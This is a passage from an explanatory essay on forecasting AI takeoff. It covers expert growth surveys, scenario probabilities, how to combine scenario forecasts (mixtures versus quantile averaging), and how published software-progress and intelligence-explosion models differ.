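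Economists expected little growth even if AI progressed rapidly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, reports that they cited the decades that electrification and personal computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Most of these frictions affect the economy rather than AI research, so the growth figures can't be used as a forecast of software progress. Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

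#### Do the forecasts fit together?

If the growth figures were means, the law of total probability would require their weighted average to equal the overall forecast. For 2030 the average is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or 2.47%, close to the 2.5% that economists gave. For 2050 it is 2.59%, also close to 2.5%.

But medians don't have to average in this way. A forecaster might be sure of 2% growth unless progress is rapid, expect 10% growth if it is, and give rapid progress a 14% chance. The weighted average is then 3.1%, but the overall median is 2%, because 86% of the probability lies there, and the forecasts are still coherent. The AI experts' figures for 2050 show a similar gap, with a weighted average of about 3.7% and an overall forecast of 3.0%. Some of the experts expected very high growth in the rapid scenario, which may explain the gap. Taking medians across many people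 distorts the comparison further, since the median person can differ from one question to the next.

A better test looks at individuals, and Karger and colleagues ran one. Respondents had given the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a distribution to each set and worked out what the person must believe about the other two scenarios combined. The calculation uses the fact that the overall variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

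σ² = Σ p_k · [σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²]

where p_k, μ_k and σ_k² are the probability, mean and variance of scenario k, and μ is the overall mean. Every term on the right is zero or more, so no scenario can contribute more than the total. Consider someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall with a standard deviation of 1 point, but gives a 30% chance to a rapid scenario with 6% growth and a standard deviation of 2. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.3 × (4 + 12.25), or about 4.9, while the total is supposed to be 1. No belief about the slower scenarios can repair this.

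Karger and colleagues asked respondents to reconsider inconsistent answers, but some answers remained inconsistent. The paper's text reports inconsistent answers from 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, but its table shows about 6% to 16%. For GDP growth in 2050, the table shows 16% of economists and 41% of the public giving inconsistent answers. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the fitted curves rather than from respondents' beliefs, but a forecaster should still expect to discard or query a fair number of survey answers.

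#### How much the scenarios explain

The same formula divides the overall variance in two. The σ_k² terms measure uncertainty within scenarios, and the (μ_k − μ)² terms measure the differences between them. Karger and colleagues split each part again, into uncertainty in one person's mind and disagreement between people. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares were:

| | One person's uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
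|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Knowing whether progress was rapid would therefore remove only about 5% of the variance. Economists disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about which level AI would reach. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against a view they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that such disputes are mainly about the pace of AI progress.

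The 5% is partly a result of the method. The researchers had percentiles only for the rapid scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate ones. The difference between those two therefore counts as variation within a scenario. Treating the economists' median growth figures as means gives a rough idea of the effect. With two scenarios, the differences between them make up 5.1% of the variance, which matches the published result, and with three they make up about 8.5%. The scenarios also combine research, creative work and robotics, so two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about AI, although Karger and colleagues think from the written explanations that this effect is small.

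Even 8.5% is low, but the figure depends on the outcome being forecast. To illustrate their method, Karger and colleagues invented two forecasters who expect 6% or 8% growth with rapid progress and about 2% without it, and who are fairly sure of each number. Differences between scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. The share for the example's friction tree should be closer to 89%, because scarce compute and human-only steps directly limit the software progress it forecasts. Its scenario probabilities therefore need more care than those in a GDP forecast.

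### Vote shares and probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a larger group of experts repeatedly. In February 2026 the panel's economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the median among the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. The two surveys had different respondents as well as different dates, so it is unclear how much opinion had changed. The two groups' median forecasts of growth to 2030 under rapid progress were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

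LEAP's first use of these scenarios, in 2025, led to a dispute over how to interpret the results. The institute had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that the slow scenario will get 30% of the votes would give the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

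A panellist might, for example, see a 20% chance of a world in which 70% of the panel would choose "rapid" and an 80% chance of one in which only 10% would. For that panellist, the probability that a majority chooses "rapid" is 20%, the most likely vote share is 10%, and the expected vote share is 22% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%). The panellist could answer the question with either the most likely or the expected share, so the panel's average may mix the two.

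Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity. Murphy defended presenting the results as probabilities that a scenario best matches reality, arguing that a panel's collective verdict is a reasonable way to settle a question with no objective measure. This approach also lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. Murphy agreed, however, that the report should have clearly stated the "best matching" condition and its reliance on the panel's verdict. The institute later changed the wording, and by December 2025 the report stated that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

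The correction was right, because an expected vote share is only the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel will agree on what happened. Karger and colleagues also refer to an expert panel's judgement of the best match, but they describe their figures as probabilities of the scenarios, so the objection about vote shares has less force against their 14%. That figure is still a forecast of a panel's verdict rather than of a measured quantity.

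Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no option for AI to stagnate. Murphy answered that "best matching" already covers anything slower than the slow scenario and anything faster than the rapid one. That makes the three options exhaustive, but it doesn't settle Bouchard's other worry, that an ambitious lowest option leads people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The slow category is also awkwardly wide for studying frictions, because it would include both a complete halt in 2027 and steady but modest progress until 2030.

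### The case against giving probabilities

Some planners prefer to publish scenarios without probabilities, as the UK government did with its AI scenarios for 2030. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction.) They advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging instead of debating precise probabilities. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

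Their main reason is that nobody can check the probabilities. Artificial general intelligence has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it, and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over. AI researchers may be poor forecasters, superforecasters may know too little about AI, and there is no evidence on which group to trust more. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry worked towards.

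Climate researchers also disagreed in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and had declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) that officials cannot judge how serious a risk is without some idea of its probability. He argued that if experts refuse to supply probabilities, users with less knowledge will invent their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. He showed that with equal weighting, the estimated chance of severe warming depends heavily on which scenarios and climate models the user includes.

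Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observation, but future emissions depend on social choices that nobody can repeat or sample. In their view, attaching expert probabilities to future emissions would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

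Schneider has the stronger argument about users. The equal-share bias suggests that people given a set of unweighted scenarios will lean toward giving each one the same probability, so whoever writes the set influences the forecast by choosing how many pessimistic scenarios to include. RAND's approach also requires judgments about probability, because a planner with a limited budget has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on.

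Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest when the uncertain event is a decision. A tree that conditions on decisions, as the example does for government halts and long voluntary pauses, already removes many of those events. The objection is weaker for questions such as whether experiments need more compute as models grow, because nobody chooses the answer and evidence could settle it.

Many decisions need only a rough probability, although the complaint about false precision is fair. If a government can spend $1 billion now to avoid a $20 billion loss under rapid AI progress, the spending is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of rapid progress exceeds 5%. About three-quarters of the economists in Karger and colleagues' study put that probability at 6.7% or more, so most of their disagreement would not affect the decision. If the same protection cost $2 billion, the threshold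 would be 10%, which is the median economist's answer, so the government would have good reason to pay for a better estimate.

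## Combining the scenarios into one forecast

To combine the scenarios, a forecaster needs to know how likely each one is and how the outcome would vary within it. So far the example has covered only whether the milestone (a hundredfold fall in training compute within three months) arrives within 24 months of the start date. From here on, the quantity to forecast is T, the number of years from the start date to the milestone, however long that takes.

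The calculation starts with the four listed scenarios and assumes for now that nothing else intervenes. Suppose new evidence on how experiments scale has raised the probability that compute binds from 50% to 60%. The probability that human-only steps remain is still 75% if compute binds and 50% if it doesn't. As before, all the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Median T | Chance that T is under 1 year | Contribution to the forecast |
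|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Neither friction | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 0.5 years | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| B. Human-only steps alone | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 2 years | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| C. Scarce compute alone | 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% | 6 years | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| D. Both frictions | 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% | 20 years | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 100% | – | – | 20.0% |

The basic equation reaches the milestone in about six months, the time given for A, if progress is already three times as fast as today when AI systems do 90% of the research. The frictionless run of the same equation took about 17 months because it began at today's pace. In D, the ceiling on progress will often be below ten times today's pace. In that case, progress can't reach the milestone until there are more chips or AI systems learn the remaining tasks.

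### The mixture

Within each scenario T has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, so about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The chance that T is less than t years in scenario k is

P(T < t given k) = Φ( ln(t / m_k) / 0.5 )

where m_k is the scenario's median and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Multiplying each result by the scenario's probability and adding them up gives the mixture. For one year, the total is 20%, nearly all of it from A. For two years, the deadline in the original question, it is 30%.

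The median of the mixture is 7.0 years, but reporting "about seven years" as the forecast would be a mistake because only 9.5% of the probability lies between five and nine years. The median falls in this sparse range because A and B lie almost entirely below it and D almost entirely above it. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 37 years.

The link between the two frictions also affects the result, because frictions that tend to occur together make both the fastest scenario (A) and the slowest (D) more likely. Human-only steps remain in 65% of cases overall. A forecaster who wrongly used 65% on both compute branches would cut the probability of A from 20% to 14%, the probability of D from 45% to 39%, and the chance of reaching the milestone within a year from 20% to 15%.

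### Averaging quantiles instead

Another way to combine distributions is to average their quantiles. The forecaster averages the scenarios' medians to get the combined median, does the same with their 5th percentiles, and so on. With scenarios this far apart, it is natural to average the logarithms of T:

0.20 ln 0.5 + 0.20 ln 2 + 0.15 ln 6 + 0.45 ln 20 = 1.617

This gives a median of e^1.617, or about 5.0 years. The combined distribution is also lognormal and has the same width on the log scale as each scenario's distribution.

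| | Mixture | Quantile average (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.36 to 37 years | 2.2 to 11.5 years |
| Chance that T is under 1 year | 20% | 0.06% |
| Chance that T is 5 to 9 years | 9.5% | 38% |

The quantile average almost eliminates the fast case, which contradicts the forecaster's own beliefs. A forecaster who gives A a 20% chance, and believes the milestone would have a 92% chance of arriving within a year if A holds, has to put the overall chance of arrival within a year at 18% or more.

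The quantile average also depends on how the forecaster expresses T. Averaging quantiles of T in years gives a median of 10.4 years, while averaging quantiles of speed, 1/T, gives 1.8 years. The mixture doesn't change, because the chance that T is under a year is the same however T is expressed.

Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that a quantile average's variance doesn't depend on how far apart the component means are. In the example, raising D's median from 20 years to 2,000 would move the log-scale average later but leave its width on that scale unchanged, so the greater disagreement between the scenarios would add no uncertainty to the forecast.

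Cooke recommends quantile averaging for interpolation. If a forecaster has worked out T for r = 1.2 and r = 1.6 and wants a rough distribution for r = 1.4, a mixture would have two humps where there should be one, while averaging the quantiles gives a sensible distribution in between. Quantile averaging also suits several noisy estimates of the same distribution. Three modellers who run the same equations for scenario A, but estimate r from different small samples, could average their quantiles to cancel some of the sampling error. The forecaster would then mix that average with the other scenarios.

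### Evidence from epidemics and expert surveys

Epidemiologists have compared the two rules in simulations and against real outbreaks. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) simulated a disease in a population of 1,000 and combined the predictions of four models. Two models assumed lasting immunity, which limited the year's cases to 1,000. The other two assumed that immunity wanes after 26 weeks on average, so the disease either dies out after one wave or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000 cases. The mixture kept both possibilities, but the quantile average put its second peak between them, at 1,000 to 1,500 cases. The mixture scored better against simulated observations 84% of the time.

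For the worst week of the outbreak, however, quantile averaging scored better 54% of the time, and 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. That week comes before immunity wanes, so the models disagreed mainly about how fast the disease spreads. Howerton, Runge and colleagues conclude that a mixture is right when differences between predictions represent real uncertainty about the future, and a quantile average when they are more like sampling error. The friction scenarios fit the first case, like the immunity example, because compute either is a bottleneck or isn't.

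The simulation was a fairly easy test, because the true values always came from within the range that the models covered. The mixture also did better on real influenza forecasts. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts of weekly hospital admissions from 42 models over two American flu seasons. On a score that rewards narrow intervals but penalises misses, mixtures improved on a simple baseline by 27% and the quantile average by 16%. The mixtures' 95% intervals contained the actual number 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the quantile average. But one season peaked unusually early and high, which favours wide intervals, and quantile methods were more reliable in the milder season.

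Studies of human forecasters conflict on whether it is better to average quantiles or probabilities. Cooke tested both rules on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. At the 5% significance level, Cooke rejected the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies and of the equally weighted mixture in two. By contrast, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, found that quantile averaging did better on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), reports that quantile averaging also does better when the individual forecasts have large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a rule between the two and treats the choice as an empirical question.

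No takeoff has been completed, so that data doesn't exist, but a scenario tree doesn't need it to settle the choice. The tree's weights are probabilities of mutually exclusive cases, so the law of total probability requires the mixture. The distribution for A is meant to be right only if neither friction occurs, so the well-known objection that mixing well-calibrated forecasts makes the result too wide doesn't apply. That objection concerns forecasters who each predict T under all circumstances. The evidence from forecasting contests matters more for combining takeoff models, whose weights may not be probabilities.

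The same distinction rules out trimming, a popular adjustment to mixtures that drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each point and averages the rest. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that a trimmed mixture of COVID-19 models beat both an untrimmed one and a median-based version of quantile averaging. Trimming helps when an outlying model is probably wrong. In the friction tree, it would discard A and D at the one-year mark and cut the chance of an early milestone from 20% to about 5%, although the forecaster has no reason to doubt either scenario.

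### Adding the residual branch

No takeoff model describes the futures in the residual branch, but a forecaster can still bound the overall probability of an event without guessing when the milestone would arrive in those futures. If the residual branch has probability w and the event has probability p given the listed scenarios, the overall probability lies between (1 − w)p, if the event never happens in the residual branch, and (1 − w)p + w, if it always does.

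With the 20% residual from the previous section, the chance of reaching the milestone within a year is between 16% and 36%. This range is always as wide as the residual. If the forecaster could describe half of the missing futures and fit them into the listed scenarios without changing the scenarios' relative weights, the residual would fall to 10% and the range would narrow to between 18% and 28%.

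The median is much less certain, because so little probability lies near it. With a residual of 10%, the median could be from 4.9 to 9.6 years, and with 20%, from 3.1 to about 13 years.

To give a single figure, the forecaster has to choose a distribution for the residual. A broad one, such as a lognormal with a median of five years and a log standard deviation of 1.5, gives a 14% chance that T is under a year. With a residual of 20%, the combined figure is 19%. This is close to the 20% from the listed scenarios only because the forecaster chose a distribution that gives a similar answer. Publishing the bounds as well lets readers see how much that choice could matter.

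Experience with COVID-19 suggests that residuals should be large. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues report that unanticipated variants invalidated the scenarios in 7 of the hub's 14 published rounds of projections, after an average of 22 weeks. From the thirteenth round onwards, the hub included possible new variants in its scenarios, and the researchers judged that those scenarios stayed valid. A forecaster can similarly give an unlisted friction its own branch if it keeps coming up.

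### Choosing which number to report

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single number to summarize a forecast depends on the penalty for being wrong. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. If being late is worse than being early, or the reverse, the best summary is a quantile other than the median.

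A developer preparing security measures for the milestone, for example, might judge each year of being late to be nine times as bad as each year of being early. It should then aim for the date by which the milestone has a 1 in 10 chance of having arrived. That date is six months after the start in the mixture of listed scenarios, but about 2.7 years after the start in the quantile average. If neither friction occurred, the milestone would almost certainly have arrived before the later date.

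Other decisions depend on a threshold. A government deciding whether to pay for an emergency plan that is useful only if the milestone arrives within a year needs the 20% probability, or the range of 16% to 36%, not the median. The mean of T is 11.8 years, and D alone accounts for 87% of it. The mean would be useful to someone paying a fixed sum each year until the milestone, but it gives very little information about the chance of a fast takeoff.

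When takeoff is measured by economic output, the average forecast depends heavily on the fastest scenario. If output grows for 30 years at 30% a year in A, 10% in B, 5% in C and 2% in D, it rises by a factor of 2,620 in A, 17 in B, 4.3 in C and 1.8 in D. The probability-weighted average is 529, and the median is 4.3. A supplies 99% of the average despite having a probability of only 20%, so an economist who reported only the average would mostly be describing A. Cutting A's probability from 20% to 15% would lower the average by about a quarter.

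Compound growth causes this, because the gap between the fastest path and the others widens every year. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, describes the reverse effect. Economists value a future dollar at the amount that would grow into a dollar by then, and at high interest rates that amount shrinks quickly as the date moves further away. If the four growth rates were possible interest rates, a dollar in 30 years would be worth 29 cents today on average, and the 2% scenario would account for 84% of that value.

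To base a decision safely on either average, a planner needs some view of what the money is worth to the people who receive it. Freeman (2010) proves that choosing projects by their average future value can lead a planner to reject ones that would increase expected utility. Someone who values every doubling of income equally would value the gamble in the example the same as a certain 14-fold rise in output, far below the average of 529.

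### Moving five points

The scenario probabilities are judgements, so the forecaster should check how sensitive the forecast is to them. A simple test is to move five percentage points from one scenario to another and recalculate the mixture. The figures below leave out the residual branch.

| Change | T under 1 year | T under 2 years | Median T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 30.2% | 7.0 years |
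| Five points from A to B | 15.8% | 27.7% | 7.0 years |
| Five points from A to D | 15.4% | 25.2% | 9.2 years |
| Five points from D to A | 24.6% | 35.1% | 5.1 years |
| Five points from C to D | 20.0% | 30.1% | 8.7 years |

Moving five points of weight between scenarios can change the probability of an outcome by at most five points, but there is no such limit on how far the median can move. Each year between five and nine holds only about 2.4% of the probability, so moving five points from one side of the median to the other shifts it by about two years.

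The earlier revision to the compute question shows the same instability. Raising the chance that compute binds from 50% to 60% increased the median from 3.9 years to 7.0 years. The chance of reaching the milestone within a year changed less, falling from 25% to 20%. A reader who saw only the medians might overestimate how much the forecaster's view of takeoff had changed.

The table also suggests that if a decision depends on the milestone arriving within a year, more research would be most useful on the probability of A, since how the rest divides between C and D matters little.

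## Choosing takeoff models and making their outputs comparable

All the scenario forecasts so far use one research equation or a variant of it. A forecaster who doubts that equation can run the same scenarios through other takeoff models and combine the results. Combining them is useful only if the models differ in substance and forecast the same event. Published takeoff models do differ in substance, but they rarely forecast the same event.

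Two models differ in structure if no choice of parameter values lets one reproduce the other's results. Changing r from 1.2 to 1.9 in the basic research equation only changes a setting. A model with continuous progress differs in structure from one in which every improvement takes three months, because only the continuous model can reach infinity at a finite date. Models can also differ in which inputs can grow, how those inputs combine, and which outputs feed back into research.

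### Models based on training compute

Two of the older models are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025. Both start from an estimate, guided by the human brain, of the compute needed to train an AI system that matches people in all areas. They measure progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

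Both models divide AI research into many tasks, and AI systems take over more of them as effective compute grows. Research input depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute available for experiments and the compute available for running AI workers. A version of the basic research equation turns that input into better software, which raises effective compute again. Both models therefore already include scarce compute and tasks that only humans can do.

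The models' main output is a date for human-level AI. The Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated settings put the median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### Models of software progress alone

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies the basic research equation from the moment AI has fully automated AI research, with compute fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r as 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% at the central estimate, multiplies it by six at the top of the range, and cuts it by a third at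 the bottom.

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model has three stages:

1. AI becomes able to replace a developer's entire coding staff. The model dates this by extrapolating the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time.
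2. AI's research taste reaches the level of the best human researcher.
3. AI advances to superintelligence, where its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Experiment compute is limited throughout, so extra coding labour helps less and less. In the third stage, sustained acceleration usually has to come from getting more out of each experiment. This happens if research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In 38% of runs it does, and better taste alone makes each doubling of capability take less time than the last.

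The model also gives a takeoff time. With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Compute can grow in these runs, but not in Davidson and Houlden's calculation.

When this group replaced its previous model, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The new equations accounted for more of that change than new evidence did.

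### Weak links and feedback through the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use a task model to study economic growth. A weak link is a task that output depends on and that abundant work on other tasks cannot replace.

Tadepalli applies nearly the same mechanics to AI research and derives the limit that weak links set. If people must still do a share h of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited on the rest, research can rise to at most

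h^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could do alone. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. At σ = 0 the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and a human share of 5% limits research to 20 times the human level. At σ = 0.61, the value in GATE, the same 5% allows about 2,200 times. The example's cap of 20 for human-only steps therefore assumes no substitution at all.

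The limit rises as the human share shrinks, so acceleration can continue if automation advances quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a larger model. The model links several research sectors, so progress in one helps the others, and it lets higher economic output fund more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years.

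Their condition for explosive growth uses a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in one stock, such as software efficiency or chips, speeds up the accumulation of itself or another stock. Growth explodes if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of these feedbacks, exceeds 1. Suppose software and hardware each have an elasticity of 0.6 on their own progress and 0.5 on each other's. Growth in either sector alone would slow over time, but the eigenvalue for the pair is 1.1, so together their growth accelerates.

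Cunningham and colleagues point out that this condition reduces to one for software alone if AI has no effect on the economy. A forecaster who runs the network model across a range of values for the economic link, starting at zero, has therefore already included the software-only version, and adding it separately would count it twice.

### Models calibrated to current AI research

Cunningham and colleagues get their 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress from a test that multiplies three quantities and checks whether the product exceeds 1:

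- the returns to research, r, or efficiency growth divided by growth in research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They set the first quantity to 1, because efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, and estimate the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate its actual value using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Index scores had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when measured benefits were close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

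Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But the threshold is just as uncertain. They also cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below 9%, so the same equations would give the opposite result.

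Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute on those tasks. In this model, better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency. If capability stalls, human tasks become the bottleneck. If efficiency stalls, automation only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Each therefore needs its own return above 1:

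efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = g_α / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, g_ν the growth rate of efficiency, and g_α the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers g_α from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI systems can do every task up to a certain length, and estimates how much research work lies beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Excluding the part of the trend due to more compute, the capability return is 3.45.

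Tadepalli then draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability return does in 37%, only the efficiency return does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

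The estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One, based on the prices of running open models, is 1.17 a year, which would give a return of 1.36. Another, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is 0.09, which would give a return of about 0.1. Tadepalli pools four estimates, so the 49% depends heavily on the weight each one gets.

### How the form of the equation decides the result

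Two equations can fit the same data equally well and still give very different forecasts. Suppose that today software efficiency, A, is 1, it is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year (which doubles it in about eight months), and each 1% improvement raises the growth rate by 1%. A power law, in which the growth rate equals A, fits these facts. So does a growth rate of 1 + ln A, a form of what Ord writes as A log A.

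To add a feedback loop with a fixed generation time, let improvements arrive only every three months, with each adding a quarter of the annual gain that the power law gives at the start of the loop. The three versions give these values of A:

| Time from today | Power law | A log A | Power law with a three-month loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
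| 12 months | infinite | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 24 months | none | 595 | 3,200 |

The continuous curves differ in how long each further gain takes. The time for a small gain is the gain divided by the current speed, and Ord adds these times from today's level to infinity. If the speed is proportional to any power of A above 1, the total is finite, so A reaches infinity in finite time. The total is infinite if the speed is proportional to A log A, although A still grows faster than any exponential. This speed could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

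If every loop takes the same time, A stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is. A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the loops shorten fast enough, and Ord finds that the cutoff for "fast enough" is sharp. If the nth loop takes 1/n as long as the first, A stays finite at every date even if each loop multiplies it by 2^A, but if the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 as long, A reaches infinity at a finite date even if that loop adds only 1/n.

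Ord concludes that a measured elasticity above 1 is limited evidence of an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the equation behaves far beyond the data. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would look explosive, but the curve would never become vertical. For a 24-month forecast, the length of the loop matters more than behaviour at infinity. In the example above, the three-month loop lowers A at nine months from 4.0 to 2.3, a cut of a little over 40%.

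A forecaster should therefore include at least one model with an explicit delay, such as the one in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). Its reproduction number, R_AI, is the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI exceeds 1. However much research a developer does, the growth rate of these gains cannot exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement starts to help research. If R_AI is 2 and the delay is six months, a gain takes at least six months to double. Burtsev presents the model's numerical scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts, so a forecaster would have to supply distributions for its inputs.

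Models also differ in how they combine algorithms and compute. Most multiply the two, so better algorithms keep helping when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until compute grows, so a software intelligence explosion stalls regardless of r. The evidence partly supports this alternative. According to Tadepalli, one study attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on scale.

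All these models also assume that research gets harder as technology advances. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay, describes a theory in which improving any one product gets harder but entrepreneurs move on to new products that still have room for improvement. The essay raises the concern that effective altruists, who have done much of the work on takeoff, have relied too heavily on the older theory. A model of AI research based on the newer theory would add more to an ensemble than another estimate of r.

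### Making the outputs comparable

The forecaster first has to choose one event and use every model to forecast it. In the running example, the event is a hundredfold fall in training compute within three months, and T is the time until it happens. The forecaster can read T directly from a model's path for software efficiency, but not from a date for superintelligence alone.

A claim such as "each doubling of capability comes faster" can also be true on one scale and false on another. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broader abilities, if AI gets better mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check.

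An acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency only doubles. A model that tests for acceleration today could correctly detect this spurt, while a model of long-run growth would correctly exclude it.

Next, all the models need the same starting point, which in this example is when AI systems do 90% of research work. Davidson and Houlden start at full automation, so the forecaster has to add the time from 90% to 100%. That time could be infinite if AI never takes over some tasks. Tadepalli's model can start at a 90% share, but Cunningham and colleagues' test applies to the present.

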